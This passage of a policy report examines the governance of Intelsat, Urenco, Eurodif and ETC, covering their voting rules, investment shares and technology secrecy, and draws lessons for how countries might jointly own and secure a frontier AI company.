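Making the agreement interim was a concession to the Europeans, who, according to Carter, feared "perpetual domination by US technology" and wanted another chance to negotiate once their own industries had caught up. The Americans wanted to use their advantage while it lasted. In a position paper for a meeting in Rome in February 1964, which is among the State Department papers, they wrote that their bargaining power might be greatest while only they had the rockets and the technology.

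The founders therefore wrote a timetable into the agreement. The committee was to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, the United States would call a conference within three months of the report, and the new terms were to take effect by 1 January 1970. The members missed an earlier deadline on a smaller question they had also postponed. They had promised to agree on arbitration rules within three months of August 1964, but they signed in June 1965 and the rules came into force only in November 1966, according to the entry for UK Parliament's *Agreement on Arbitration* (1965).

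The interim agreement was to stay in force until its replacement took effect, so missing the deadline carried no penalty. While the delay lasted, COMSAT stayed in charge and the other members remained bound by terms they wanted to change.

The opening American offer would have changed little. *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967) proposed keeping the joint venture and a single manager on COMSAT's model, and adding an annual assembly of all members. A later American briefing paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, described this assembly as "generally of low key importance" and proposed keeping COMSAT as manager "at least for the present".

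The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. Washburn, who later led the American delegation, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that its first chairman had expected to finish in a single conference. The talks took 27 months. The first deal had been quick because the group was small, but Intelsat had 69 members when these talks began and 79 when they ended. A preparatory committee met three times in 1969 to narrow down the proposals. In 1970 Japan and Australia put forward a compromise package, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. The final conference approved the text in May 1971.

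The new agreements then needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, who also had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment. The United States held more than half, so it could have blocked the new terms alone. Acceptance took until December 1972, and the agreements came into force in February 1973. In *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, the COMSAT lawyer English (1969) had argued that the permanent terms could replace the interim ones without every member's accession, provided that any member left out received a fair financial settlement.

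| Issue | Interim terms, 1964 | American proposal, 1967 | Permanent terms, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | COMSAT | One manager, with functions like COMSAT's | COMSAT on a six-year contract, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Meeting of all members | None on a regular basis | Annual assembly | Assembly of governments with one vote each, and a separate meeting of signatories |
| Limit on the largest member's vote | None | 50 per cent | 40 per cent |
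| Satellites outside the joint system | No procedure, since the aim was a single system | Domestic satellites, after technical checks | Regional systems too, after a review |

The central dispute was over COMSAT's management of Intelsat. The other members objected to a private American company running an international organization, and they wanted Intelsat's own staff to take over quickly. Under the compromise, Intelsat's staff first took over finance and some administration, while COMSAT continued the technical work until 1979. After that, Intelsat was still to contract out as much of the work as practicable. Washburn thought that COMSAT's leaders mostly accepted the change as inevitable, though James McCormack, then its chairman, seemed to take it as a personal defeat.

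The Europeans had already sought an assembly of governments in 1964, as a regular meeting where each country could raise complaints on equal terms, but Welch had refused. Carter thought such a meeting would have eased some of the pressure on the later talks, though he admitted this was speculation. It would have been a small concession, because a meeting for airing complaints needs no power to make decisions.

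The Europeans' other main demand was the right to launch their own regional satellites. The Americans had wanted a single global system, and France was the most vocal opponent. Under the compromise, a group of countries planning a regional system had to submit it to Intelsat, whose assembly would judge whether it was technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether it would cause the organization significant economic harm. Washburn stressed that these findings were only recommendations.

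The Europeans had won less than this suggests, because they still needed American rockets. The State Department read the clause to mean that a regional system's backers had to persuade two-thirds of the assembly that it would do no such harm. If they failed, the United States would treat that as a negative finding, and it acknowledged that this reading limited an earlier promise to launch European satellites.

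The interim terms had by then lasted eight and a half years, through Intelsat's first four generations of satellites. Frontier AI changes much faster, so partners in an AI developer could find that the important decisions about safety and access had been made before they had a proper say. The Europeans could also expect to be stronger by the time they renegotiated, whereas partners of an AI leader whose advantage is growing would be weaker. Those partners would do better to write the later terms into the first agreement, such as a lower voting limit for the leading country and an end date for its management contract, and have them take effect automatically if the talks overrun.

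## Dividing votes by investment and use: Intelsat's rules worked through

Before founders can limit the leading country's vote, they have to agree on how to divide votes. Intelsat gave each member an investment share, a percentage based on how much it used the satellites. That share determined how much capital the member had to contribute, how much of the earnings it received and how many votes it had on the body that ran the system.

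The founders set the first shares in 1964 from a traffic forecast, because the satellites did not exist yet. From 1973 Intelsat recalculated the shares every year from what its members had paid to use the system.

### From use to capital and votes

The permanent formulas are in the Operating Agreement, the financial companion to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971). All users paid the same rate for the same type of service, so their bills were a fair measure of their use. Intelsat took the charges a member owed for the previous six months and divided them by the number of days they covered:

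- Use = charges owed ÷ days charged
- Investment share = the member's use ÷ all members' use

A member with fewer than 90 days of charges counted as having no use, but every member held a share of at least 0.05 per cent. New shares took effect on 1 March each year, and Intelsat adjusted them between those dates if a member joined or left.

When Intelsat needed new capital, each member paid its share of the total. Members also had to settle up for the satellites they already owned, because a member whose share had grown now owned more of them:

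- Payment for a larger share = (new share − old share) × net value of Intelsat's assets

The net value was the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts, adjusted if Intelsat had paid members too much or too little return on their capital. Members whose shares had shrunk received the money.

Intelsat spent its revenue first on running costs and operating funds. It then repaid members' capital as the satellites depreciated, and used what remained to pay members a return on their money. The governing board had to set this return close to world interest rates, with an allowance for risk, so membership was more like making a loan than owning shares with no cap on returns.

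Members also had to contribute in proportion to their investment shares if a tribunal ordered Intelsat to pay a claim that its insurance did not cover. The Tin Council's creditors had no such promise from its members.

Suppose that the members together pay $300,000 a day in charges, that one of them pays $12,000 of this, and that Intelsat's net assets are worth $300 million. That member's traffic then doubles, while everyone else's stays the same:

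| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Member's charges per day | $12,000 of $300,000 | $24,000 of $312,000 |
| Investment share | 4.00% | 7.69% |
| Stake in existing assets | $12.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Payment towards $50 million of new capital | $2.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Yearly return, at an assumed 10% | $1.2 million | $2.3 million |

The share falls just short of doubling because the member's extra traffic also raises the total. The member pays the others $11.1 million for its larger stake. Another member that began with half of all use would drop from 50 to 48.1 per cent and receive about $5.8 million of that payment.

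A member's votes changed later than its investment, because new shares counted for voting only from the next yearly meeting of the investors. If the traffic had doubled halfway through the six-month period, the first recalculation would also have captured only part of the increase, giving the member a 5.9 per cent share.

A poor country with fast-growing traffic might not have $11 million to spare. It could ask for a smaller share than its use called for, though no smaller than its old one, and Intelsat granted the request as far as other members were willing to take up the difference. Those members put in the capital and received the votes that went with it. Apart from the 0.05 per cent minimum, taking up shares that others had declined was the only way a member could hold more than its use justified, so a rich member could not simply buy control.

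Unlike other traffic, ordinary domestic traffic raised a member's investment share but not its vote. Domestic traffic did count towards votes if it crossed the high seas or another country's territory, as American calls between the mainland and Hawaii did.

### The 1964 shares and the American majority

The founders based their shares on the long-distance telephone traffic they forecast for 1968. Planners had prepared the figures at a Rome meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in 1963, and traffic experts refined them in Montreal in April 1964. This account comes from an American proposal of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. According to Forethought, the forecast included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by counting calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto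 Rico.

The annex to the 1964 agreements, in the UK Foreign Office edition, lists 19 prospective members. To make room for newcomers, all existing shares were to shrink in proportion, but the newcomers' original shares could not exceed 17 per cent in total. Each founder was therefore sure of keeping at least 83 per cent of its opening share if it kept up its payments:

| Member | Opening share (%) | Lowest share after newcomers (%) |
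|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.63 |
| Britain | 8.4 | 6.97 |
| France | 6.1 | 5.06 |
| West Germany | 6.1 | 5.06 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 3.11 |
| Australia | 2.75 | 2.28 |
| Italy | 2.2 | 1.83 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 1.66 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 | 1.66 |
| Belgium | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Spain | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Netherlands | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Sweden | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Denmark, Norway and Portugal, each | 0.4 | 0.33 |
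| Ireland | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Austria | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Vatican City | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1 per cent, which is probably a slip for 61.0, since the 19 shares add up to exactly 100 only with the higher figure. Forethought also writes that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. That fits an opening share of 61, which could fall only to 50.63. An opening share of 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9, less than a majority.

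The shares applied to an estimated capital cost of $200 million, so the United States was to pay $122 million and Vatican City $100,000. Members did not have to contribute beyond that estimate. If one declined to do so, the others could pay in its place and take over part of its share. The 1964 shares could therefore change with members' willingness to pay, but not with traffic. In 1967 the American government predicted "a substantial imbalance" between shares and real use by 1969, and proposed the yearly recalculation that the members later adopted.

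### Why 12.5 and 8.5 per cent mattered

Under the 1964 rules, a member needed a 1.5 per cent share for a seat on the governing committee, and smaller members could combine their shares to reach it. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5 per cent, as did Spain and Portugal together, which suggests that the drafters had such groups in mind.

Each representative's vote equalled the share they represented. The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, which the United States held by itself. It could not hold a meeting alone, however, because a quorum required representatives whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's vote by at least 8.5 percentage points.

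Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, charges to users, large contracts and launches. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member's share, which at the opening shares meant 73.5 per cent. The other members together had only 39 per cent, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States. That veto would have lasted until the American share fell to 43.75 per cent, well below its guaranteed minimum.

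The United States still needed 12.5 points from its partners. Britain's 8.4 points were not enough, nor were the 12.2 that France and West Germany held together. The European members held 30.5 points and could block a listed decision if they voted together.

Canada, Australia and Japan made this much harder. They had 8.5 points between them, so with their support the United States needed only four more. Britain, France or West Germany could supply those alone, or Italy and Switzerland could do so together. Forethought notes that the Americans had insisted on bringing the three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the European bloc.

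For some decisions, Canada, Australia and Japan were enough by themselves. If the committee had not agreed within 60 days of a proposal, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 points for choosing satellites for global coverage, and for budget items, contracts and launches connected with the first satellite or with global coverage. A united Europe could therefore delay the first global system for two months, but could not stop it if those three countries supported it. Britain's 8.4 points were just too few for the United States to use this rule with British support alone. Later improvements to the system needed the full 12.5 points however long the committee took.

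New members upset this balance. As soon as the first one joined, the shares of Canada, Australia and Japan shrank and their total fell below 8.5 points. But newcomers from outside Europe weakened the Europeans more. Once such newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three countries together had 12.5 points, enough to pass any listed decision with the United States, provided the newcomers had seats and voted with the Americans. The United States wanted poorer countries in the system for political reasons, but their arrival also reduced American dependence on Europe.

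### The four organs of 1973

The permanent agreement replaced the single committee with four organs. Its main text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| Organ | Members | Voting on substantive matters | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One vote each, two-thirds majority | Amends the main agreement, gives findings on separate international satellite systems, confirms the Director General |
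| Meeting of Signatories | Investors | One vote each, two-thirds majority | Raises the limit on capital, sets general rules for charges and access |
| Board of Governors | Larger investors and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use, with a second route by number of Governors | Decides on satellites, budgets, contracts and charges, appoints the Director General |
| Executive organ | Director General and staff | None | Manages the system under the Board's direction |

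The Assembly normally met every two years and the Meeting of Signatories every year, while the Board had to meet at least four times a year. No organ could interfere with another's powers unless the agreements allowed it. A majority of governments could therefore express a view about a satellite contract but could not take the decision away from the Board.

Forethought describes voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted by use, but under the treaty each investor had one vote. The difference mattered when Intelsat wanted to grow. The Operating Agreement limited its net capital and outstanding capital commitments to $500 million, and the Board could exceed this limit by only 10 per cent on its own authority. Any further increase needed the approval of two-thirds of the signatories voting. With 79 members, the number Intelsat had in 1971, 27 could block an increase even if each held only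 the minimum share, for a combined 1.35 per cent of the capital.

Small members could get a seat on the Board in two ways. They could combine their shares to meet the minimum for a seat, which the Meeting of Signatories reset each year to keep the Board at about 20 Governors. Or five or more members from the same region could form a group with its own Governor, however little they had invested. There could be at most two such groups per region and five in total. The American delegation had itself suggested seats for groups of five in a February 1969 position paper.

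No Governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the Board's votes. If a member's share gave it more, the other Governors divided the excess equally, and this favoured the smaller ones. The Board had to seek unanimity, and if it failed, a substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four Governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it.
- All the Governors except three or fewer supported it, whatever their share of the votes.

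Each Governor had one vote on procedural questions. The chairman decided which questions were procedural, and two-thirds of the Governors present and voting could overrule that decision.

### Counting the votes under both sets of rules

Applying the 1973 rules to the founders' opening shares shows the effect of the change most clearly. For the first Board, the share of the thirteenth-largest investor set the minimum for a seat. On the 1964 list that investor was Sweden, with 0.7 per cent. The six smaller members could have formed two groups, for example Denmark with Norway, and Portugal with Ireland, Austria and Vatican City. The Board would then have had 15 Governors.

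The United States would have lost 21 of its 61 points to the cap, and each of the other 14 Governors would have gained 1.5. Britain's vote would have risen from 8.4 to 9.9, and Sweden's would have more than tripled, from 0.7 to 2.2.

| Coalition | 1964 rules, on the fourteen listed matters | 1973 rules, on the Board |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61 points: cannot pass, can block | 40 points: cannot pass, needs three other Governors to block |
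| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 points: can pass only where the 60-day rule applies | 53 points: cannot pass |
| United States, Britain, France and West Germany | 81.6 points: can pass | 65.1 points: needs one more Governor |
| All European members | 30.5 points: can block, but only for 60 days on some matters | 47 points: can block |
| Everyone except the United States | 39 points: cannot pass | 60 points: can pass, with 14 of 15 Governors |

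The cap reduced the United States' share of the votes, and the second way of passing decisions removed its veto. With 40 per cent of the votes, it could always prevent the others from reaching two-thirds, but 12 of the 15 Governors could still pass a decision by number alone. To block one, the United States needed three allies, who could be very small investors. The Board also had a quorum if no more than three Governors were absent, so a large investor could not deny it a quorum by staying away on its own.

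The original US proposal would have preserved the American veto. The 1967 paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* combined a 50 per cent voting cap with a two-thirds majority and offered no other way to pass a decision. The United States would then have needed 16.7 percentage points of the vote from its partners to pass a decision, instead of the 26.7 it needed under the final terms.

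At these shares, the rule that a two-thirds majority had to include at least four Governors would have had no effect, because the three largest votes came to only 57.5 per cent. It was a safeguard in case two or three members grew large enough to decide everything.

### Did the votes speed up decisions?

Forethought reports that the 1964 committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but gives no count of the votes taken. Weighted voting therefore cannot have saved time mainly by letting the majority outvote the minority.

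It may still have saved time by shaping what the members agreed to. A European representative who knew that the United States could pass a contract after 60 days with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan had good reason to ask for changes early instead of refusing outright. The final decision would then be unanimous even though the voting rules had largely determined it. The dispute over NASA's satellite fits this pattern, because the American chairman persuaded the committee after a heated debate, though a chairman might also have persuaded a committee whose members had equal votes.

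In its 1967 proposal, the American government credited Intelsat with developing advanced technology "efficiently and quickly", but it was praising an arrangement it dominated, and it did not separate the effect of the voting rules from that of American technology or COMSAT's management. Testing how the voting rules affected the speed of decisions would require the dates on which proposals reached the committee and the dates on which it decided them, as well as the same data for a similar body with equal votes.

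The case that the yearly recalculation saved time is stronger. The members needed four years of talks and ratifications to replace the 1964 terms. Under the permanent terms, voting power could shift every year without a new negotiation. By 1989–90 the American investment share had fallen to about 24 per cent. At that level the 40 per cent cap no longer affected the United States, which needed other members' votes even to block a two-thirds majority.

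### Does voting by use entrench the largest user?

The largest user can vote for satellites that suit its own traffic. If those satellites lead it to use the system more, it gains more votes and can shape the next generation of satellites as well. Because votes depend on present use, a country with no ground station has almost no vote, even though it may have the most to gain from a system designed for places like it.

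The American paper of 1967 called use the "fairest and most logical" basis for investment, and there is a good argument for basing votes on use too. The largest user also supplied the most capital and bore the largest share of any loss. With equal votes on the Board, members that had paid very little could have committed the largest user to paying for an expensive satellite. The largest user's power over prices was also limited, because Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same service.

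The formula does not automatically favour the largest user either. A member's share rises only if its use grows faster than the total, and American use grew more slowly than everyone else's. The objection is much stronger against the 1964 shares, which came from a forecast and guaranteed the United States a majority whatever happened to its traffic. The committee chose Intelsat's satellites under those shares until 1973, except for Early Bird, which COMSAT had already ordered.

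Voting by use therefore spreads power when the other members are catching up and concentrates it when the leader is pulling ahead. When the leader is pulling ahead, the cap and the rule allowing nearly all the Governors to outvote the largest investor protect the smaller members. This case is the more likely one for an AI company whose leading member adopts the company's models faster than the rest.

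## Separating government control from management and guarding sensitive technology: Urenco and Eurodif

Intelsat's members could share satellites without worrying much about what a partner would do with them. Uranium enrichment is more dangerous to share, because a country that learns to build enrichment machines can also make material for bombs. Two European companies of the early 1970s dealt with this in opposite ways. At Urenco, all three partner countries had access to the technology, and each government had a veto over where it went. At Eurodif, the other partners owned shares and received enriched uranium, but only France, which hosted the plant, knew how it worked.

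### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each made progress with the gas centrifuge before they signed a treaty in Almelo on 4 March 1970. Article I of the treaty, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), required them to promote joint companies that would build enrichment plants and run them commercially. Each government, or the businesses it nominated, could take part on an equal footing. Because governments could nominate businesses, two utilities rather than the German government could hold Germany's third of Urenco.

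Each government had an equal say over Urenco, regardless of how much enrichment its power stations needed, whereas votes at Intelsat were weighted by use. Article II set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each government and a chair that rotated every year, and required its decisions to be unanimous. Any government could therefore block a decision, but only on subjects assigned to the committee.

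| Subject | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Secrecy rules, and safeguards against use in weapons | Joint Committee |
| Sending centrifuge know-how, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries | Joint Committee |
| The companies' founding documents and owners, and changes to either | Joint Committee |
| Sites of major plants | Joint Committee |
| Research that the governments paid for jointly | Joint Committee |
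| Financial terms of the main contracts | Joint Committee at first, then managers |
| Prices, borrowing, staff, routine purchases and research at the companies' own expense | Managers |

The last row is an inference. The treaty contains no list of managers' powers, so they had whatever the committee did not.

The governments supervised spending closely only at the start. Until the companies had built capacity for 350 tonnes of separative work a year, the committee had to approve any clause with major financial implications in a main contract. Separative work measures how much enriching a plant does, and 350 tonnes (350,000 separative work units, or SWU) a year would have supplied about three large reactors. Founders of an AI company could similarly approve the large contracts until the first data centre is running and leave later ones to the managers.

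On paper, the governments could still have interfered a great deal. The committee could decide on "appropriate measures" whenever a technical or economic development was likely to affect the business significantly, and the companies had to obey its directives. Each government could also use exports as leverage because, according to the IAEA group, sales outside the three countries needed the partners' unanimous agreement. The division between politics and business therefore depended partly on the governments' restraint.

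In Article III, the three governments promised not to support commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the joint companies. Eurochemic's founders never made such a promise about reprocessing. A government that wanted to start new commercial research on centrifuges had to offer the programme to the joint company first. If the company did not accept within four months, the government could go ahead alone. It then had to offer the company the results on fair terms, and could use them itself only if the company did not take up that offer within another four months. A partner could therefore pursue an idea that the others disliked, but could not surprise them with a finished competing technology. Four months mattered little in the nuclear industry of the 1970s, but an AI developer could lose its lead in that time, so the periods would have to be much shorter for an AI project.

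The same article protected a partner whose demand grew faster than the others'. The companies had to do their best to fill orders from customers in the three countries, even if this meant building new capacity. If money was short, they still had to fill the order as long as the customer's government, or firms in that country, covered the gap. This rule would suit an AI company better than Eurochemic's veto over new plants, since a member that needed more computing power could pay for it.

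In Article VI, the governments promised that nothing from their collaboration would help any country without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to obtain them. They also promised that the joint companies would not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, accepted no general ban on military use of the technology.

Any government could leave the Treaty of Almelo on a year's notice once it had been in force for ten years, so the earliest possible departure was in July 1982, but none has left. A departing government would stay bound by the rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards until the partners had agreed on replacements. An AI treaty would need the same provision, because a member that withdrew would still know how the models work and might keep a copy of the weights. But the provision could be hard to enforce.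 Under the Treaty of Almelo, any government can block arbitration of a dispute by objecting on security grounds.

### From equal thirds to national plants and back

Urenco was supposed to develop a single centrifuge design and exploit it centrally. But the partners had already invested heavily in their own designs and did not want to write off the money. According to the IAEA group, they agreed in 1974 that each could keep developing its own design, to find out which would work best in new joint plants.

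The partners also stopped sharing the plants equally. Each was originally to own and finance a third of every plant, wherever it stood. The first German-owned capacity was in the Netherlands, because an enrichment plant in Germany was politically too sensitive. By the mid-1970s the partners disagreed about when to build more capacity and how to market it. They changed the formula so that the national shareholder put up two-thirds of the money for a plant and its partners the remaining third. Later they raised the national share to 90 per cent. If the other two split their part equally, the bills for a plant costing 300 million would have changed as follows:

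| Formula | National shareholder | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 100 million | 100 million |
| Two-thirds national | 200 million | 50 million |
| 90 per cent national | 270 million | 15 million |

The Dutch, British and German businesses merged into one company in 1993, according to Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026). All the plants then had a single owner and a multinational management again.

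Urenco's history only partly supports the IAEA group's praise for this separation of managers from governments. The separation kept managers out of decisions about weapons and secrecy, but it did not give Urenco a common technology or jointly owned plants. For most of its first two decades, Urenco was closer to three national businesses with shared rules. Managers free to decide on commercial grounds alone might have chosen one design much sooner, although it made some sense to keep developing several while nobody knew which would turn out best.

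The committee also did not keep politics out of Urenco's dealings with customers. In the late 1970s many Dutch members of parliament opposed a contract to supply enriched uranium to Brazil, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dispute strained Dutch relations with Britain and West Germany before the Dutch government consented.

Still, the changes in ownership may have held the partnership together. Article I gave each partner the right to an equal stake but did not oblige it to take one, and the Joint Committee could approve a new division without amending the treaty. A partner that saw no need for another plant could let another partner pay for it, so it had less reason to use its veto.

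### Eurodif: shares without the secrets

Eurodif's five member countries, including Iran, financed a single enrichment plant in France. Each country's share of the investment determined its share of the output. France kept the design of the plant's porous barriers secret from the other owners, who had no part in operating the plant.

The partners got a secure supply of fuel and a stake in a proven technology without the cost and risk of developing it. The arrangement also reassured other countries, because a partner that never saw the barriers could not copy them in a secret plant at home.

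Eurodif ran into trouble because it tied each shareholder's portion of the output to its stake. Italy had taken 23 per cent, but its nuclear power programme fell behind its plans, and it still had to take and pay for uranium it could not use. The plant could produce 10.8 million SWU a year, so Italy's share at full output would have supplied about 20 large reactors, but Italy never had more than four reactors in operation. It tried to renegotiate its position in the company.

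The IAEA group describes Iran as having the same problem and adds that Iran got back most of its original investment, but it leaves out the political dispute. Under the Shah, Iran had lent about $1 billion for the plant. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned most of the nuclear programme and wanted its money back, and the dispute with France lasted until a settlement in 1991. These changes left France with an even larger share of a plant that it already controlled.

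Eurodif's technology was also losing its advantage. Producing 10 million SWU by gaseous diffusion took about 3,000 megawatts of electricity, the output of roughly three large reactors, and that electricity could cost more than half the product's 2004 price. Centrifuges needed far less electricity. Partners who are not allowed to see how a plant works will struggle to judge how soon another method will overtake it.

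| | Urenco | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | In all three partner countries | One, in France |
| Who knew the technology | All three partners | France |
| Where the product went | Partners and outside customers | Mainly the owners, in proportion to their shares |
| What a partner gained | Know-how, a plant at home and a veto over transfers | Fuel and a financial stake without development costs |
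| What a partner risked | Leaks through another partner, and costly disagreements over designs | Paying for unwanted fuel, and complete dependence on the host |
| If a host country seized its plant | The others still had plants and expertise | The others had only a legal claim |

In an AI company based on Eurodif, the leading country would keep the model weights, and the partners would own rights to a certain amount of use. This is probably the most that a leading country would offer at first. The partners should then insist on the right to resell capacity they do not need, which would have spared Italy much of its difficulty. They would also need some protection against the leading country cutting off access, but Eurodif offers little guidance on how to provide it.

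### The Khan theft

Urenco's approach left centrifuge designs open to theft, a serious weakness that Eurodif's avoided. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. His work included translating German documents about centrifuges, which gave him access to designs well beyond what his job required. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, taking designs and information about suppliers with him.

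Khan then led an enrichment programme that produced material for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which the country first tested in 1998. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

The Treaty of Almelo already had an annex on security and classification, and the governments had promised not to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons. Neither stopped a contractor's employee from reading papers he should not have seen. The theft also undermines the founders' belief that joint oversight would keep the technology from spreading.

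Khan's theft could have happened without joint ownership, since national weapons programmes have also lost secrets to spies and a purely Dutch centrifuge project would have needed contractors too. But sharing widened the damage, because a lapse in the Netherlands exposed German designs. If each member of an AI company held a copy of the weights, they would likewise all depend on whichever member had the worst security. They would also have less warning than Urenco's partners did, because Pakistan needed years to build working centrifuges from what Khan took, whereas a thief could use stolen weights almost at once.

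### Sealed machines in the United States and France

When Urenco later took its technology abroad, the governments used a different arrangement. On 24 July 1992, the three Almelo governments signed an agreement with the United States for an enrichment plant there, which opened in New Mexico in 2010. The IAEA group cites such a plant as an extension of the Urenco model in which the host country receives the machines without access to the sensitive technology. The centrifuges arrive as closed units, and local staff can run the plant without learning what is inside them.

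France was a harder case, because it wanted a stake in the business that made the centrifuges. Areva, the French state-controlled nuclear group, needed to replace Eurodif's diffusion plant. It agreed with Urenco to set up a joint venture, Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), to develop and manufacture centrifuges for both. Urenco and Areva's successor, Orano, now each own half of ETC. The two companies remained rivals in selling enriched uranium, as the European Commission had demanded.

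The British, German, Dutch and French governments supervise ETC under the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed on 12 July 2005 and which took effect a year later. The text, reproduced in the UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), copies much of the Treaty of Almelo. A Quadripartite Committee, with one representative from each government, decides unanimously on transfers of technology to other countries, changes in control of ETC and the sites of its factories, but its listed powers do not include prices or production schedules.

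The treaty goes further than its predecessor in several ways:

- Owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly, does not entitle anyone to its classified information, and the four governments must each enforce this.
- A national agency in each country must promptly report any loss of secrets, or reasonable suspicion of one, to the other countries, and then investigate it.
- French plants that use ETC's centrifuges must stay under international inspection and may not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.
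- ETC may not discriminate between customers or plants within the four countries, so neither owner can use it to starve the other of machines.

The Treaty of Cardiff runs for 30 years and then renews automatically every ten years. Governments that want to leave must give at least a year's notice before a renewal, so none can leave before 2036. Under the Treaty of Almelo, governments have been free to give notice at any time since 1981.

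ETC is the nuclear industry's most useful template for an AI company. Its ownership can be shared widely while knowledge of the technology stays with a small cleared staff. Its owners can also compete with each other while buying from it. An AI equivalent would hold the weights and training methods, and its shareholders would receive computing capacity or access to models to sell in their own markets.

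Sealing off the technology would protect an AI model less well than it protects a centrifuge, though. Enriched uranium reveals very little about the centrifuge that made it, but a competitor can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one. And if the weights run in partners' data centres, the company has to protect them on equipment it doesn't control. Running the models at a few sites guarded by the company would be safer, but it would make the other members more dependent on the host countries.

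### Owners, orders and new plants

In 2013 the British government announced that it wanted to sell its third of Urenco. The Dutch government also prepared to sell, and the two German utilities were already looking to sell their shares after Germany decided to give up nuclear power. No sale took place. Under the Treaty of Almelo, the Joint Committee has to approve any change in the company's owners, so each of the three governments could block a sale, even of shares it did not own. This veto protects the technology but makes shares hard to sell.

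The German government now appears to want to buy the Urenco shares that the utilities have been trying to sell. In November 2026 the investment magazine BÖRSE ONLINE carried an agency report that the draft federal budget for 2027 included a new item of €4 billion for stakes in energy companies. According to the newspaper *Die Welt*, the money was for the third of Urenco that RWE and E.ON hold, a price that would value the whole company at about €12 billion. Sources in parliament confirmed the plan to the news agency dpa, but the ministries and the utilities declined to comment.

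Demand for Urenco's services has grown as Western utilities try to stop buying from Russia. Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) reports an order book of €27.3 billion, up 28 per cent in six months. Revenue for the same half-year fell 22 per cent from a year earlier, to €645 million. The order book can grow while revenue falls because it consists of contracts for future deliveries.

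The new orders have led Urenco to expand at all four of its sites. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* gives these figures, partly from the company's annual report for 2025:

| Plant | Capacity before expansion (million SWU a year) | Planned addition | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | 5.1 | 1.5 | 2030 |
| Eunice, New Mexico | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2027 |
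| Gronau, Germany | 3.6 | About 0.3, by the panel's estimate | Not announced |
| Capenhurst, Britain | Not given | A line for more highly enriched reactor fuel, up to 27 tonnes a year | Early 2030s |

The American expansion shows how fast Urenco can move once it has customers and a site. It announced the plan in 2023, began installing machines in 2024 and started production in the first new group of centrifuges in May 2025. By October 2026 six of the eight groups were running, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026). Two months earlier it had broken ground in New Mexico for more capacity, with the American energy secretary present.

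Public money has more influence on the Capenhurst project. The plant will make high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains 5 to 20 per cent uranium-235 and is meant for new types of reactor. Russia was the only commercial supplier when the British government decided to support the plant, and the government awarded Urenco £196 million in May 2024, according to the UK Government's *statement on civil nuclear fuel use*. Construction is due to start in 2028. One owner can therefore get the company to build something the market would not yet pay for, as long as that owner contributes the money.

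### The British military request

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence. In November 2024 the British government had told parliament that it was already exploring ways to restore a defence fuel cycle (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). British nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making it in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which ended its own production in 1992.

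The promise in Article VI that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium covers only uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons", so it does not apply to submarine fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* concludes that the treaties do not rule out the British plan. The panel, a group of independent arms-control experts, thinks Britain would most likely build a separate military plant with centrifuges from ETC.

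| Rule | What it restricts | Effect on a separate British plant, in the panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Article III | Commercial enrichment outside the joint companies | None, because the plant would not be commercial |
| Almelo, Article VI | Help to countries without nuclear weapons, and weapons production by the joint companies | None, because Britain has nuclear weapons and the plant would stand outside Urenco |
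| Almelo, Article VII | Urenco's plants must be under safeguards | None, for the same reason |
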